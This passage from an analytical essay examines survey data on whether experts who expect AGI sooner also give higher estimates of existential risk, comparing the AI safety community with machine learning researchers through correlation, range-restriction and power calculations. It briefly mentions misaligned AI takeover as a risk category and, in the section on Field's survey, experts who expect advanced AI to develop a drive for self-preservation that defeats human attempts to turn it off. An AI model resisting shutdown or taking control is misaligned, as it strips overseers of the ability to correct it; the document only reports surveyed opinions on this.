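Samotsvety also put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 38% if AGI arrives by 2070. Based on the conditional estimate of 31%, misaligned takeover would make up about four-fifths of that risk, though this treats AGI and transformative AI as the same thing. Using the 25% estimate instead would give two-thirds, but that estimate isn't comparable with the 38% because it includes the possibility that transformative AI never arrives.

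When a poll asks about catastrophe before a fixed date, a later AGI arrival also leaves less time for a catastrophe to follow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters and domain experts who disagreed about AI risk over the next century. Even some of the sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). A poll that stopped at 2100 would have made them look much less worried than they were.

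The Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) avoids this problem by counting from the arrival of AGI. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2090 both consider the five years after it arrives. Five years may be too short for a gradual catastrophe, but a pollster could use the same wording with fifty years.

### Different readings of the same question

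Four people with identical beliefs could give answers in which AGI dates and risk estimates have a correlation of −1, if they define the terms differently. Suppose they all expect AI to do all office work in 2031 and all physical work too in 2035. They also all put the chance of extinction at 10% and the chance of either extinction or permanent disempowerment at 35%. If two of them count only office work as AGI and include disempowerment in the risk, they answer 2031 and 35%. If the other two require physical work and count only extinction, they answer 2035 and 10%.

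Inconsistent definitions create a link between timelines and risk estimates when the people who use the broader definition of AGI also use the broader definition of catastrophe. This could happen if some respondents learned both definitions from the same essays or colleagues. If respondents were instead split evenly among the four possible combinations of definitions, the definitions would create no correlation. A pollster can't correct for this link afterwards without knowing which definitions each person used.

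### Shared premises and general pessimism

Heninger (2022) suggested in *Against a General Factor of Doom* that some people may first decide how bad the future looks and then answer every specific question to match. He got the idea from a survey of climate experts. The experts who expected severe damage and had little confidence in current efforts were more opposed to geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, although he would have expected them to be more open to it.

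For AI, he listed nine questions, including how soon AGI will arrive, how hard it is to teach an AI a value system, and how hard it is to enforce rules on AI research. He had a vague impression that many people's answers were correlated across the whole list, but no good evidence for this among safety researchers. He also checked three pairs of related questions in the 2022 round of ESPAI. One pair was the chance of human-level AI within ten years and the chance of extinction because humans lose control of it. He saw no apparent correlation in any of the pairs, though he gave no coefficients.

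In the LessWrong comments on *Against a General Factor of Doom*, one reader argued that timelines and P(doom) *should* be heavily correlated, because early AGI leaves less time to prepare. Another suggested that both answers rest on the premise that current research will by default lead to AGI with little warning.

But the second reader thought that this premise could not easily explain why the same people also believe institutions couldn't coordinate even with more time. The first agreed that such beliefs should correlate only mildly with timelines, and that a stronger correlation would be a sign of general pessimism. A third reader said that their own answers were correlated because they all came from one underlying model of AI. Correlated answers alone can't show whether that person has a good model or is just pessimistic.

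If a poll also measures the shared premise, an analyst can estimate how much of the link remains among people who agree about it. This is a *partial correlation*:

$$r_{xy \cdot p} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xp}\,r_{yp}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xp}^2)(1-r_{yp}^2)}}$$

where $x$ is the timeline, $y$ is the risk estimate and $p$ is agreement with the premise. Suppose that agreement has a correlation of −0.5 with the AGI year and +0.5 with the risk estimate. The product of the two is −0.25, so the top of the fraction is −0.25 − (−0.25) = 0. A single premise with moderately strong links to both answers could therefore account for the whole correlation in the Summit survey.

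Unlike a correlation created by a deadline, this one would reflect a real difference in how worried people are.

### Reporting pressure and random error

Some respondents may soften their answers about both risk and timelines to avoid looking alarmist. In a comment under Bensinger's results, a person who had taken the August 2020 survey by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett recalled feeling odd about giving a risk estimate of 65% when they expected many respected effective altruists to say 10%. They gave their honest figures anyway. But in a couple of conversations, they had caught themselves giving unusually low probabilities of transformative AI within ten years to people who they thought would dislike high ones.

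Bensinger thought that someone who calls a danger unlikely but worth attention sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who calls it likely sounds like a doomsday prophet. Another commenter doubted that this explained why the figures in his poll were higher than most published estimates. Three earlier surveys had also been anonymous, but their figures were lower than his.

The correlation changes when only some people shade their answers. Suppose that in a large group, private timelines and private risk estimates are unrelated, with standard deviations of 4 years and 24 percentage points. If half the group, chosen at random, report AGI four years later and risk 20 points lower than they believe, their answers combine later dates with lower risk, which creates a correlation of about −0.17 across the whole group. If they shade by only two years and ten points, the correlation is about −0.05.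 Modest shading is therefore not enough to explain the Summit result.

People who are comfortable giving an early date but not a high risk may understate only the risk. This adds variation unrelated to timelines, which weakens the correlation. A link could also appear if the same people exaggerated both how soon AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.

Random error weakens the correlation in a predictable way:

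$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{q_x q_y}$$

where $q_x$ and $q_y$ are the shares of the variance in the dates and risk estimates that reflect people's settled views. If these are 80% for dates and 60% for risk, a true correlation of −0.36 shows up as −0.25. The low share for risk is plausible, since one person in Bensinger's poll said that a change of mood could move their answer by tens of points.

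However, a bad mood can make someone report both an earlier date and a higher risk. The errors in the two answers are then no longer independent, and they strengthen the correlation instead of weakening it. Researchers could help detect this by asking the same people again a few weeks later and correlating each person's date from one round with their risk estimate from the other. This removes the effect of any mood that lasted only a day.

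### Lifland's thread on risk by arrival date

In September 2022, the forecaster Eli Lifland polled readers of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum on the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrived in each of five periods. Most polls don't ask how AI risk varies with timelines, and Lifland wrote in *Forecasting thread* (2022) that he knew of no earlier survey that had. The thread later became a Metaculus question, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022), with almost the same periods.

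| AGI arrives | Votes in the thread | Median risk | Lowest and highest | Metaculus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 39 | 87% | 3%, 99% | 50% |
| 2025–2030 | 41 | 74% | 3%, 99% | 50% |
| 2030–2040 | 42 | 65% | 3%, 96% | 28% |
| 2040–2060 | 40 | 45.5% | 2%, 87% | 16% |
| After 2060 | 41 | 34% | 2%, 63% | 15% |

The vote counts and medians leave out a second set of votes by Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who voted on both forums by mistake. The Metaculus figures are from a copy made in late 2025, and the last figure covers only arrival before 2100.

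The thread's votes are public, so we can follow individuals across the questions. Of the 35 accounts that answered both the first and last questions, 33 gave a lower risk for AGI after 2060 than for AGI before 2025, though they disagreed enormously about the level of risk for any given date. The respondents were volunteers who knew that others could see their names.

This helps explain why a correlation across people could be weak. Taking the middle of each period, the thread's median risk falls by about 1.3 percentage points a year between 2035 and 2050. If everyone's risk estimate fell at that rate, and their other disagreements were unrelated to their timelines, the correlation would be the rate times the standard deviation of the dates, divided by that of the risk estimates. With the Summit survey's spread of risk estimates (24.2 points) and an assumed 4 years for the dates,

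$$r \approx -1.3 \times \frac{4}{24.2} \approx -0.21.$$

That is close to the −0.25 the organisers reported. One should expect a weak correlation if the attendees held this belief, but the match doesn't prove that they did. Lifland's own estimates fell only from 55% to 50% between the same two periods, which would give a correlation of about −0.06.

Lifland explained why he expected the date to matter "a fair bit but not an overwhelming amount". He saw about a 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe, which he divided into three kinds of success:

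- In 10% of all cases, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and the date probably makes little difference.
- In 20%, researchers solve it through hard technical work. More time would let the field grow, but might not bring more time with powerful systems to study.
- In the remaining 20%, governments and companies also slow down development. A later date might bring more warnings before disaster, but the leading developers could by then be less willing to cooperate.

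*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a rough estimate of how much a delay would reduce AI risk. Its author put the risk from superintelligent AI at 50% if it had been built in 2022, and guessed that alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point a year. The risk to humanity's future from natural disasters such as asteroid strikes is only about 1 in 10,000 per century, so on those figures a delay would be well worth the extra exposure to them. But delay could also give people time to develop other dangerous technologies, such as engineered organisms, without help from a safe superintelligence. AI itself could become more dangerous because of war, or because a large stock of computing power allowed sudden progress once developers found the right methods.

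Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* adds that if AGI comes late, progress after AI begins to automate its own research will probably be slower.

A question about the risk if AGI arrives late can mean different things to people with early and late timelines, as Kokotajlo pointed out. If he had shared a colleague's later timelines, his overall P(doom) would have been below 50%. But he expected AGI much sooner, so when he imagined it arriving in 2042, he also had to imagine what had delayed it. For example, an accident in 2025 might have led to a ban that lasted until North Korea built AGI, and such a world could be very dangerous. His risk estimate for AGI in 2042 was therefore higher than it would have been if he had expected AGI then.

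### Agreement that delay helps, with no correlation

Four invented respondents show how a poll could miss a belief that everyone in it shares. Each is nearly certain of the date:

| Respondent | Expected AGI year | Risk if AGI arrives in 2030 | Risk if it arrives in 2050 | Reported risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2030 | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| N | 2030 | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| P | 2050 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
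| Q | 2050 | 60% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose four survey respondents all think that delaying AGI by 20 years would lower the risk by ten percentage points. M and N expect AGI early. P and Q expect it late but think alignment is harder, which exactly cancels the effect of the delay. The average reported risk is therefore 40% in both pairs, and the correlation between date and risk is zero. Recruitment into the safety community could produce this pattern, so a zero or weak correlation is poor evidence that respondents think the date doesn't matter.

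### Questions that would separate the explanations

A pollster could add a few questions to the usual two:

- **What is the chance of AGI by 2100, and how likely is a catastrophe within 50 years of its arrival?** If the correlation between timelines and the second answer is much weaker than the correlation between timelines and risk by 2100, the deadline created much of the original link.
- **How likely is a catastrophe if AGI arrives in 2030, and how likely if it arrives in 2050?** The difference between one person's two answers shows whether they think late AGI is safer, whatever the other respondents believe.
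- **How much would an enforced ten-year delay, starting now, change the risk?** Everyone then considers the same reason for the delay, which avoids Kokotajlo's problem.
- **Will present methods lead to superhuman AI without a major new idea?** If the link disappears among people who give the same answer, this premise may explain it.
- **How well will humanity handle dangers that have nothing to do with AI?** If people who expect AGI early are also unusually gloomy about the next pandemic, general pessimism becomes a more plausible explanation.
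- **Did your answers include disempowerment, and did your date include physical work?** The analyst can then compute the correlation separately for people who read the questions in the same way.

To measure the effect of social pressure on answers, the pollster could promise anonymity to a random half of respondents and tell the other half that their answers will appear under their names. If the named half gave later dates and lower risks, and the two were more strongly correlated in that half, a likely cause would be that people adjust their answers when others can see them.

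## Comparing the safety community with machine learning researchers

Testing whether timelines and risk estimates are more strongly correlated in the safety community requires the same correlation for machine learning researchers at large. The obvious source is ESPAI, a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts has timelines and risk estimates from the same people, but nobody seems to have published the correlation between them, so the two groups can't yet be compared.

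### What AI Impacts asks

In 2023, AI Impacts emailed about 20,000 researchers who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues, including the conferences NeurIPS and ICML. It offered them $50 and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reported that 15% took part in the survey.

Surveys of machine learning researchers use high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as their milestone, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so someone who expects a nuclear war in the 2030s should not give a later date because of it.

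Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Fitting a curve to each person's three answers and averaging the curves gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. But the answers depended heavily on the format. People who answered in years put HLMI 17 years away, while people who answered in probabilities put it 34 years away.

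Everyone also received a risk question that was conditional on HLMI. They assumed that it would exist at some point and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". This question has no deadline, so doubting that HLMI will arrive by 2100 is no reason to give a lower answer. Each respondent then got one of three more direct questions, chosen at random:

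| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, given HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, from humans' inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

### How to get the missing number

The anonymised answers are public. In 2023, 1,714 people gave a usable date for HLMI, and at least 1,640 of them must also have answered the conditional risk question. With a sample that size, chance would move the correlation by only about 0.05 in either direction.

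AI Impacts assigned the two date formats at random, so the format a person received is unrelated to how worried they are. Mixing the formats would therefore add noise to the dates and weaken the correlation. An analyst could instead rank the dates within each format, compute a correlation for each and average the two. Ranking also handles answers of "never", which the researchers recorded as 100,000,000 years.

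AI Impacts has already published some of the work. Tom Adamczewski's report (AI Impacts, 2024) covers how to analyse the survey's date forecasts, and Ben Weinstein-Raun's reanalysis of the 2023 round, published the same month, comes with open-source code.

Heninger saw no apparent correlation in the 2022 round, but this is weak evidence that there is none. Only 162 people answered that year's question about extinction through loss of control, and about half of respondents gave probabilities for fixed years. He therefore probably had usable answers from 80 people at most, and a correlation in a sample of that size has to reach about 0.22 to be distinguishable from chance.

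The randomly assigned extinction questions could also be used to test how much a deadline matters. Of the people who gave a date, about 800 probably received the question without a time limit and about 400 the version limited to 100 years. If timelines correlated much more strongly with answers to the 100-year version, the deadline would probably be the cause. With these numbers, a difference of about 0.12 between the two correlations would be statistically significant.

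### Trends and regions are poor substitutes

Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. The average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, while the average answer to the general extinction question rose only slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%. In the next round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the forecast moved earlier and risk estimates rose, as expected. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, the 1,580 respondents in the analysis put HLMI at 2042, and the median extinction risk doubled to 10%.

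As with the LessWrong medians, changes between rounds are weak evidence about individuals. Someone could also argue for or against a link by choosing which pair of years to compare.

Regional differences have the same weakness. Respondents who did their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. They also gave higher median risks of extinction or disempowerment, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. This fits the expected pattern, but it compares groups, so an analyst would also need to compute the correlation within each region.

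Other surveys of machine learning researchers have asked about both timelines and risk. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that recontacted people from the 2016 round, whose combined forecast for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076. The respondents seemed optimistic about AI's effect on humanity. Because the survey followed the same people, an analyst could check whether those whose forecasts moved later also became less worried.

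In a much smaller survey from October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and 22.3% said that AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. These respondents have the earliest possible timeline, and in their view humanity has already survived the arrival of AGI. If many of them see little danger, they could weaken or reverse the correlation between short timelines and high risk estimates, even if it holds among everyone who still expects AGI in the future.

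### Field's survey of 111 experts

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* includes safety researchers and other AI experts in one sample, which may make them easier to compare. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Most of the people he contacted had published at NeurIPS, while most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge that he also attended. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), before and after reading a short passage about AI.

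He found two clusters of opinion. People who saw AI as a *controllable tool* tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, that future AI will have no goals of its own, and that humans can always turn it off. People who saw it as an *uncontrollable agent* expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation, and were more familiar with ideas from safety research.

Field's question about timelines was when we *should* build AGI, with answers from "never" to "as fast as possible". People in the tool cluster, who worried less, preferred shorter timelines. These answers are preferences rather than forecasts, so they don't show that people who expect AGI sooner worry less.

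One statement comes closer to a forecast. The average ratings before the reading passage were:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

Field described agreement with the first statement as highly correlated with other beliefs. But that statement combines a prediction about when AGI will arrive with a judgement about whether to worry. Someone who expects AGI in 2070 but is afraid of it will disagree with the statement, and so will someone who expects AGI in 2030. Part of any correlation with the second statement therefore results from how the statements are worded.

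Differences between the professions' average ratings would also produce a correlation of about 0.1 between the first two statements, even if ratings of the two were unrelated within each profession. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample, and each of their average ratings is a multiple of one-seventh, so there were probably only seven of them, far too few to estimate a correlation within that group.

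Across the survey's whole sample, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. This combination of late timelines and little worry is common among machine learning researchers and rare in the safety community. It would tend to produce a negative correlation between AGI arrival dates and risk estimates in ESPAI.

### When a group's dates are close together

The Summit survey found a correlation of −0.25 in a group where half of the predicted dates fell within a five-year range. Such a narrow range can hide a link between timelines and risk estimates. If everyone in a poll expects AGI between 2031 and 2036, differences in their dates can explain only a small part of their disagreement about risk, however much they think an extra year would help.

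Statisticians have a standard correction for range restriction, called Thorndike's Case 2. In the Summit survey, the correlation between date and risk is −0.25, so the date accounts for 0.25², or 6.25%, of the variance in risk estimates. If dates in a wider population had twice the standard deviation and each year made the same difference to risk, the part of the variance due to the date would quadruple from 6.25 to 25, while the rest would stay at 93.75. The date would then account for 25/118.75, or 21%, of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of −0.46.

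In general,

$$R = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

where $r$ is the correlation in the narrow group, $R$ is the corrected one, and $u$ is the standard deviation of the wider population's dates divided by the narrow group's.

The formula rests on three assumptions. People must enter the narrow group only because of their dates, not also because of their risk estimates. The same straight line must fit both populations, and people's risk estimates must differ from that line by the same typical amount at every date. The safety community clearly breaks the first assumption, since fear of AI is one of the main reasons people join it.

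Risk estimates offer a way to test the other two. If the wider population follows the same line, its greater range of dates should also make its risk estimates more spread out:

| Spread of dates compared with the Summit | Corrected correlation | Implied standard deviation of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Same | −0.25 | 24.2 points |
| 1.5 times | −0.36 | 25.1 points |
| 2 times | −0.46 | 26.4 points |
| 3 times | −0.61 | 29.6 points |
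| 5 times | −0.79 | 38.3 points |

In their preprint of the ESPAI results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) gave standard deviations of 22 to 26 points for the three extinction questions. The comparison is rough because the Summit question covered all causes. But if machine learning researchers' dates are several times as spread out as Summit respondents' dates, their risk estimates don't vary nearly enough for the formula to hold. A correction to −0.79 would not be credible, and even −0.46 is better treated as an illustration than as an estimate for ESPAI.

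The correction doesn't reduce the uncertainty either. Applying it to both ends of the Summit survey's 95% interval, with dates twice as spread out, gives a range from −0.74 to +0.02.

A better approach is to compare slopes as well as correlations. If the relationship is linear, selecting people by their timelines alone doesn't change the slope, which is how many percentage points the risk estimate falls with each extra year on the timeline. But slopes are hard to compare between groups with very different risk estimates. At the Summit survey's rough slope of 1.5 points a year, a researcher's 5% estimate would fall to zero with fewer than four extra years. An analyst could also compare proportional changes, such as whether adding ten years to the timeline halves the risk estimate.

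### How people enter the field

Recruitment can change the correlation even if nobody changes their mind after joining. Suppose that 1,000 people know enough about AI to consider a career in safety. Each expects AGI either early or late and considers the risk either high or low. In the whole population, early dates and high risk go together slightly. The last three columns show who joins under different patterns of recruitment:

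| Views | Population | Either view is enough | Each view doubles the chance | Only both together matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, high risk | 300 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Early, low risk | 200 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Late, high risk | 200 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Late, low risk | 300 | 6 | 15 | 15 |
| Correlation of date and risk | −0.20 | +0.17 | −0.18 | −0.50 |

When either view is enough, 10% of the people who hold at least one of them join, compared with 2% of those who hold neither. The correlation changes from negative to positive because few of the people who expect AGI late and aren't worried join, and they accounted for much of the original negative correlation.

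If each view doubles the chance of joining (5% with neither view, 10% with one and 20% with both), the correlation hardly changes. If 30% of people with both views join but only 5% of everyone else does, the correlation becomes much stronger. So recruitment doesn't always weaken the correlation. Its effect depends on how much less likely people with only one view are to join than people with both.

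Someone who expects AGI in 2060 but thinks it will probably be a disaster has a much better reason to work on safety than someone who expects it soon and sees little danger, who could help build AGI instead. Recruitment therefore probably depends more on risk estimates than on timelines, though this is a guess about motives. If 10% of people with high risk estimates and 2% of people with low ones joined, the correlation in the example would weaken from −0.20 to −0.15.

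*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard University event gave an average risk estimate of 50.5% before it began, against 16.2% in ESPAI's 2023 round. The paper attributes much of the gap to self-selection by people interested in AI risk, though slight changes to the wording of the ESPAI question, the answer format and more than two years of AI progress may also have contributed.

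Machine learning researchers also chose their field, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that expert surveys may overrepresent those who are optimistic about its potential. A student who thinks AI is about to stall is less likely to start a doctorate in it, so ESPAI may lack some of the longest timelines. It probably also lacks some of the shortest ones. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because they now publish less at the six venues.

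Leaving out company researchers could affect the correlation by removing many people who expect both fast progress and serious danger. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than people at the leading companies that this automation would lead to explosive growth.

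### What shared reading could do

Members of the safety community read many of the same essays and argue about them with the same people. If they all become convinced that a year's delay gives researchers time to make AGI safer, their risk estimates will depend in the same way on when they expect AGI. Discussion can also settle disagreements unrelated to timing, such as how hard alignment is. Both changes would make the correlation between expected AGI dates and risk estimates more negative.

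But discussion can also bring people's dates closer together. Suppose more discussion among the Summit survey's respondents halved the spread of their risk estimates around the best-fitting line but did not change their dates. The correlation would strengthen from −0.25 to −0.46. If discussion also halved the spread of the dates, the correlation would return to −0.25.

Summit respondents gave similar dates for AGI, but their risk estimates varied about as much as those in ESPAI, despite years of reading the same work.

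### How many respondents a comparison needs

To test whether two groups have different correlations, an analyst first applies Fisher's transformation to each correlation and then divides the difference by its standard error:

$$T = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{n_1-3}+\dfrac{1}{n_2-3}}}$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the transformed correlations and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of respondents. A value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level.

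Suppose that a survey of 1,000 machine learning researchers found a correlation of −0.10. The transformed values are −0.255 for the Summit survey and −0.100 for the researchers, a difference of −0.155. The standard error is $\sqrt{1/56+1/997} \approx 0.137$, so $T$ is about −1.13. If the two true correlations were equal, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

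Almost any plausible correlation from ESPAI would not differ significantly from the −0.25 among safety respondents. With 59 safety respondents and 1,000 machine learning researchers, the ESPAI correlation would have to be above about +0.01 or below about −0.48 for the difference to be significant.

For a proper comparison, the pollster should decide how many people to recruit before starting. A common target is 80% power, which means that if the difference is real, four out of five such studies would detect it. The calculation replaces 1.96 with 2.80 (1.96 + 0.84) and solves for the number of safety respondents:

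$$n_1 = 3 + \frac{1}{\left(\dfrac{z_1-z_2}{2.80}\right)^2-\dfrac{1}{n_2-3}}$$

With 1,000 machine learning researchers, the answer depends heavily on the size of the difference:

| True correlation, safety community | True correlation, machine learning researchers | Safety respondents needed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.40 | −0.10 | About 85 |
| −0.25 | 0 | About 140 |
| −0.25 | −0.10 | About 490 |
| −0.25 | −0.15 | About 2,600 |

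Surveying more machine learning researchers would help only a little, because most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller safety group. Even an unlimited number would reduce the required number of safety researchers only from 490 to about 330. AE Studio reached about 125 alignment researchers, so reaching 490 would take an unusually large effort.

The test assumes that nobody belongs to both groups. In ESPAI, 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts treats this as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents in the safety community. It also found that people who had thought about the subject a little or very little gave the same median extinction risk, 5%, as everyone else.

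That check protects the median but not the correlation. Suppose that a tenth of the sample expected HLMI 15 years earlier than the others and gave risk estimates 20 points higher. If the standard deviation were 20 years for dates and 23 points for risk estimates, the gap between the groups alone would contribute about −0.06 to the overall correlation. An analyst should therefore also compute the correlation without these respondents.

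The question about how much thought respondents had given to the subject also allows an easy preliminary comparison. If everyone who gave a date and a risk estimate also answered it, about 170 of them would be in the "great deal" group. Comparing them with the other respondents, who were recruited in the same way and asked the same questions, would detect a difference in correlation of about 0.16 or more. Many people in that group would not be safety researchers, but the result could show whether the link between timelines and risk estimates is stronger among those who have thought most about the subject.

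### Is the link tighter in the safety community?

The best argument that the link between timelines and risk is tighter among safety researchers is that their answers are more settled. They have usually thought about AGI dates and risk for years, while only 7.6% of ESPAI respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. The difference between 17 and 34 years shows how easily the format can change ESPAI respondents' answers. AI Impacts also asked some of them when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, and the combined forecast was 2116, almost 70 years later than for every *task*.

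When people's answers don't reflect settled views, the measured correlation is weaker than the true one. The earlier example, in which a true correlation of −0.36 was measured as −0.25, could describe safety researchers. If only half of the variance in machine learning researchers' dates and half of the variance in their risk estimates reflected settled views, the same true correlation would be measured as −0.18. The measured correlation would then be stronger among safety researchers even though the true correlation was the same in both groups.

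The argument against expecting a similarly strong correlation in the safety community starts with its members' narrow range of timelines. Machine learning researchers include many people who think AGI is too distant to worry about, as well as others who expect it soon and fear it. A sample with both groups can easily have a strong negative correlation between years until AGI and estimated risk. The safety community has few people in the first group, and its members disagree enormously about alignment, as the gap between MIRI and OpenAI in Bensinger's poll suggests.

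The argument against the safety community having the stronger correlation seems somewhat stronger than the argument for it. The Summit results show a narrow range of dates and a wide spread of risk estimates, while the amount of random error in either group is a guess. It would not be surprising if ESPAI had a correlation of −0.25 or stronger. But each extra year probably lowers a person's risk estimate by more in the safety community. Its members have higher estimates to reduce, and most of the people in Lifland's thread gave lower risks for later arrival dates.
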